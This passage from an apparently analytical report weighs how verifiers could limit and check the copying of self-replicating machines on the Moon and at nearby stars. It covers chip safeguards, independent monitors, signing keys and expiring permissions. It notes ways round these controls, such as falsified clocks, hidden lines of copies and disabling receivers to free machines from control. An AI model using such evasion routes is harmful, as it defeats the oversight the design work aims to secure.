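Part 100 would do much less to control the lunar factory, even though its new category for spacecraft with variable trajectories is likely to cover commercial lunar missions. The commission's authority comes from licensing radio, so a copy that never transmits might not need a licence. The default licence also lasts 20 years. If each round of copying took a year, the factory would finish its 13 permitted rounds seven years before the licence expired. Applicants may choose a shorter term, but a verifier would want the regulator to require one.

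### Limits built into AI chips

Designers of AI chips face a similar problem, because their customers may use the chips where no inspector can go. One group of proposals, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would place a secure processor beside each chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for a verifier to compare with the work the operator declared. It could also control which other chips its chip exchanges data with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

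*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. However, Wasil and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how well some hardware methods work in practice.

US lawmakers proposed a simpler version in May 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would require advanced chips for export to have a way of verifying their location. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building remote "kill switches" into chips, and its chief security officer argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit such switches. The same objection applies to any stop mechanism on a distant machine.

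A tamper response that destroys the chip would also be riskier in space. On Earth, the owner would replace a chip destroyed by mistake. If radiation or extreme temperatures mistakenly set off the response in one chip in 1,000 each year, a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have about a 4% chance of losing its chip during the 42-year trip to the nearest star. A designer could make the response less drastic, for example by erasing only the secret key, but after an erasure the machine could no longer prove anything to the verifier.

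### State the limit as something observable

The small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, Germany, which operated from 1971 to 1990, was in some ways easier to check than its modern successors. Its instruments drew their readings on paper charts, so inspectors could see at a glance what the plant was doing, whereas at later plants they had to search digital databases. At Karlsruhe, they recorded events from the charts for 25 tanks. The data belonged to the operator, but Ehinger and Johnson point out that falsifying several charts consistently would have taken great effort.

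A limit of 13 rounds of copying is hard for outsiders to check, because a machine built in the fourteenth round may look the same as one built in the thirteenth. The licence could add two rules that are easier to check: every copy must carry a numbered chip from Earth, and every machine must build its copies in daylight on a marked pad.

These rules burden even an honest operator. Most sites are dark for half of each lunar month, so a factory that could otherwise work at night would need about twice as long for each round, and thirteen one-year rounds would take 26 years. The operator would also need spare chips. If 2% of chips failed during construction, building 1,594,322 copies would require 1,626,859 chips. If none failed, the spares would be enough for 32,537 forbidden machines.

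The chips would limit the number of machines but not strictly the number of rounds. One line of machines could run a fourteenth round while another stopped early, and the total number of chips would still be correct. This hardly matters if the limit is meant to cap the population. If it is meant to prevent errors from building up over many generations, the verifier would still have to check the counters.

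### Give the monitor its own power and radio

The experts who advised on Rokkasho recommended sharing instruments where possible. After seeing the results, Johnson and Ehinger concluded that a verifier may do better to own and control its equipment. For the lunar factory, this would mean a monitoring unit with its own sensors, power supply and radio. If the unit only relayed numbers from the factory's controller, tampered software could feed it false readings. The unit might instead measure the current in the cable that feeds the copying equipment.

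The monitor should not be able to control the factory. Johnson and Ehinger advise against any physical connection between the inspectors' data system and the systems that run the plant. The operator would then have less reason to fear that the verifier, or someone who broke into the monitor, could shut the factory down.

The parties also have to agree on who sees the readings first. Under IAEA policy, the operator should normally submit its declaration before it receives the agency's measurements, so that it cannot adjust the declaration to fit them. The lunar monitor could encrypt its reports so that only the verifier could read them. Once the operator has declared its figures, the verifier could release the key for that period, and the operator could check that the monitor recorded only what the parties had agreed.

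An independent monitor adds mass and needs radio spectrum. A monitor that uses 5 watts needs about 1.8 kilowatt-hours to last through a lunar night of 354 hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, its battery would weigh about 9 kg, and keeping it warm would require more power. Fitting every permitted machine with such a monitor would take about 14,000 tonnes of batteries, so these monitors would be practical only at a few central sites. Each monitor would also need a radio frequency. The FCC's *Spectrum Abundance for Weird Space Stuff* (2026) describes an acute shortage of frequencies for operating new kinds of spacecraft other than communications satellites.

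### Decide who holds the keys

A machine can be designed to begin a round of copying only after it receives a message signed with the right secret key. The table compares four ways of holding the keys. The last column assumes that each holder has a 1% chance per year of losing its key permanently, independently of the others.

| Who must sign | Main advantage | Main danger | Chance that lost keys block copying within 13 years |
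|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Nobody else can interfere | The operator can approve a forbidden round | 12% |
| Verifier | The operator cannot start a round alone | The verifier can block lawful work or start a round itself | 12% |
| Both | Neither can start a round alone | Either can block lawful work | 23% |
| Any two of operator, verifier and a neutral body | The work survives one lost key or one refusal | Two holders can act together against the third | 4% |

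The two-of-three arrangement looks best for approving copying, provided that both main parties trust the neutral body. Either party should be able to order a stop alone, however, because a mistaken stop is easier to correct than a mistaken round of copying. The key that signs the monitor's reports should stay inside the monitor, where the operator cannot use it.

Gubrud and Altmann suggest that remotely controlled weapons should work only with physical keys that the operator and commander must each keep under personal control. A key ties an approval to a named person more closely than a password does, although people can still lend or lose keys. Physical keys would suit a lunar project with one approval a year. A probe's mission may last longer than anyone's career, so institutions would have to hold its keys and pass them on.

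### Freeze the software or leave it open to repair

If the software never changes, the examination before launch still applies throughout the mission, but any error the examiners missed also remains. Thorough testing does not remove this risk. The operator of Japan's Rokkasho plant built an exact copy of one of its most important measuring tanks to study before construction. Engineers still found problems when they tested the real plant, and had to make slow, expensive changes inside the tank.

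A sensible compromise is to freeze only the replication counter and the circuit that starts a round of copying, and let the operator repair everything else. The frozen part might be a few hundred lines of code in memory that nobody can rewrite. Its designers would have to get both the code and its connections to the rest of the machine right, because an update elsewhere could open a second route to the copying equipment. The verifier would therefore still have to review some updates.

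A design that fails safely needs repairs less urgently. If a fault in the fixed part always stops the copying, the operator may lose its project, but the machines still keep to the limit. For an interstellar probe, a repair would arrive at least 8.48 years after the probe reported the fault, so safe failure is much more important than quick correction.

### Let permission expire

Designers can make a machine's permission to copy expire unless a signed renewal arrives in time. The machine then stops copying by default, so the verifier does not have to notice a violation, decide how to respond and get an order through.

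A stop order can work faster than letting a permission expire. Suppose that a probe at the nearest star completes one round a year, tripling its line each time, and that Earth regularly renews its permission, with each renewal valid for two years after arrival. If Earth stopped sending renewals today, those already on their way would keep arriving for 4.24 years, and the last would remain valid for two more. The line could complete six rounds in that time and grow 729-fold. A stop order would arrive after 4.24 years and limit the growth to 81-fold, if the probe received and obeyed it. A permission that covered only one round, whatever the date, would limit the growth more tightly.

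When a probe receives no signal from Earth, its software cannot reliably distinguish withdrawn permission from a broken antenna. If the probe stops, a hardware fault can end a mission that was keeping to the agreed limits. If it carries on, anyone who wants to free the machines from control only has to disable their receivers.

If a receiver had a 2% chance of failing permanently each year, a probe with one receiver would have a 43% chance of still being able to receive signals from Earth after the 42-year flight. Three independent receivers would raise that to 81%, although a flaw in their shared design could disable all of them at once. A copy with a working receiver could also pass renewals on to its neighbours, but this would require the machines to transmit to one another, which *To evolve or not to evolve* recommends preventing.

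The people on Earth may stop sending renewals before the antenna fails. Somebody has to keep sending them for decades, through changes of government, bankruptcies and possibly wars. By comparison, the New START treaty lasted 15 years. An enemy could also jam the signal to stop the machines.

Designers can limit the harm from a mistake by having a machine stop only its copying when it receives no signal. A probe with a broken receiver could then continue its scientific work and send home the results. This seems clearly right for a lunar factory, since an engineer might eventually restore contact. The choice is harder for a probe meant to spread from star to star, because stopping the copying ends its mission. Even so, the operator loses only its project if the probe stops by mistake, whereas other people might have to live with the consequences if it wrongly keeps copying.

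### A specification for the lunar factory

The following specification assumes one factory, 13 permitted rounds and one round a year.

| Requirement | Evidence it yields | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Land one factory, after inspection | A known starting number | A second, undeclared landing |
| Fit every copy with a numbered chip from Earth, and ship the chips one round at a time | The number of chips should match the number of copies | A changed blueprint that needs no chip |
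| Build copies only on marked pads in daylight | Pictures from orbit show each round | Copying underground or in permanent shadow |
| Put a separate monitor at each chip store | A signed record of every chip handed out | A broken monitor, or chips stolen later |
| Keep the counter and starting circuit in a small fixed unit | A proof before launch and matching hashes afterwards | Jammed hardware, or a second route to the copying equipment |
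| Require two of three keys for each round | A dated record of who approved it | A machine that ignores the check |
| Make each permission expire after one round or one year | Any later copying is a violation | A machine with a falsified clock, or lawful work halted by a dead radio |
| Let either party order a stop | Tests on a few machines show whether they obey | Machines that do not receive the order |
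| Provide access, power and seal points for a robot inspector | Random checks of counters and family records | One small hidden line of copies |
| Keep an identical factory on Earth | Engineers can try to reproduce odd behaviour | Parts made on the Moon may behave differently |

Several of these requirements make up for one another's weaknesses. After the third round, there should be 27 machines, and the stores should have handed out 26 chips. If pictures show 30 machines, at least three have no approved chip or came from elsewhere. To conceal the extra machines, an operator would have to hide them from the orbiter as well as work without approved chips.

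Shipping the chips one round at a time also gives the verifier a physical way to let permission expire. If a chip weighs a gram, the first shipment weighs 2 grams and the thirteenth about 1.06 tonnes, not counting spares. The verifier could therefore hold back two thirds of the permitted population until the last round.

A serious weakness of the chip requirement, though, is that someone could remove it by changing the blueprint. Ellery's proposed machines would make their own electronics, so they would not physically need a chip from Earth. Withholding salt would be harder to get around, but salt is a less exact measure of the number of copies, so a cautious verifier would use both.

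### The same specification for an interstellar probe

Now suppose that the machine is a probe that will copy itself at the nearest star.

| Requirement | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| One inspected machine | Stays, because inspectors can count it before launch |
| Numbered chips | Weaker, because the probe has to carry the whole supply |
| Marked pads in daylight | Drops out, because nobody can watch them from Earth |
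| Separate monitor | Weaker, because it must work for decades without repair and cannot follow copies that leave |
| Fixed counter unit | Stays as a proof before launch, but later reports are more than four years old |
| Two of three keys | Stays, but asking for each permission and receiving it takes 8.48 years |
| Expiring permission | Stays, but can end the mission if the receiver fails |
| Stop order | Weaker, because it arrives at least 4.24 years late |
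| Robot inspector | Drops out, unless it travels with the probe |
| Identical machine on Earth | Stays, at least for studying the first probe |

Three of the lines keep most of their value, and all three involve examining a machine on Earth. Keys and expiry might still prevent a violation at the star, but the verifier's only evidence that they were working would be reports from the probe itself or from a monitor that nobody could check.

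### Can design replace access?

The case for design measures is strongest where a machine has to pass through a bottleneck that its designers control. CANDU reactors show that engineers can track material that inspectors cannot reach, if they plan for it early enough. A probe that makes no copies, or makes a few from a fixed supply of parts, could have a similar bottleneck. If it also needed separate permission for each round of copying, the signal delay would slow the process. Supporters can fairly say that no verification system is perfect, and that states accept nuclear safeguards even though these have missed secret facilities.

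Another view is that, beyond some distance, the only rule anyone can check is one about whether to launch at all. Every surviving safeguard at another star depends on hardware that nobody will inspect again, and machines built there would soon make most of that hardware. A verifier who discovered a violation could do nothing about it for years. Sagan and Newman similarly argue that no prudent civilisation would release self-replicating probes. Ellery and Eiben favour building in safeguards, but they doubt that designers can fully control how such machines learn and evolve. *To evolve or not to evolve* warns that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. A long list of safeguards might likewise persuade a government to approve a launch it would otherwise refuse.

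A launch would be much easier to detect than a forbidden round of copying at another star. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 125 terawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as Sweden uses in a year. That would be hard to hide. A one-gram probe would need only a millionth as much, but nobody knows how to make a self-replicating machine that small.

For a probe that copies itself from star to star, the second view seems stronger, because the evidence gets worse and the number of machines grows with each generation. The distance at which it becomes stronger depends on the machine. A slow machine with a small supply of essential parts might be acceptable at the nearest star, while a fast one that needs nothing from Earth could already be too dangerous on Mars.

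Even a rule about launches would require inspection. A probe that can copy itself might look much like one that cannot from the outside, so inspectors would have to open each probe and examine its equipment and software. A lunar factory that can copy itself could probably build a probe too, so the rule would also have to cover launches from the Moon.
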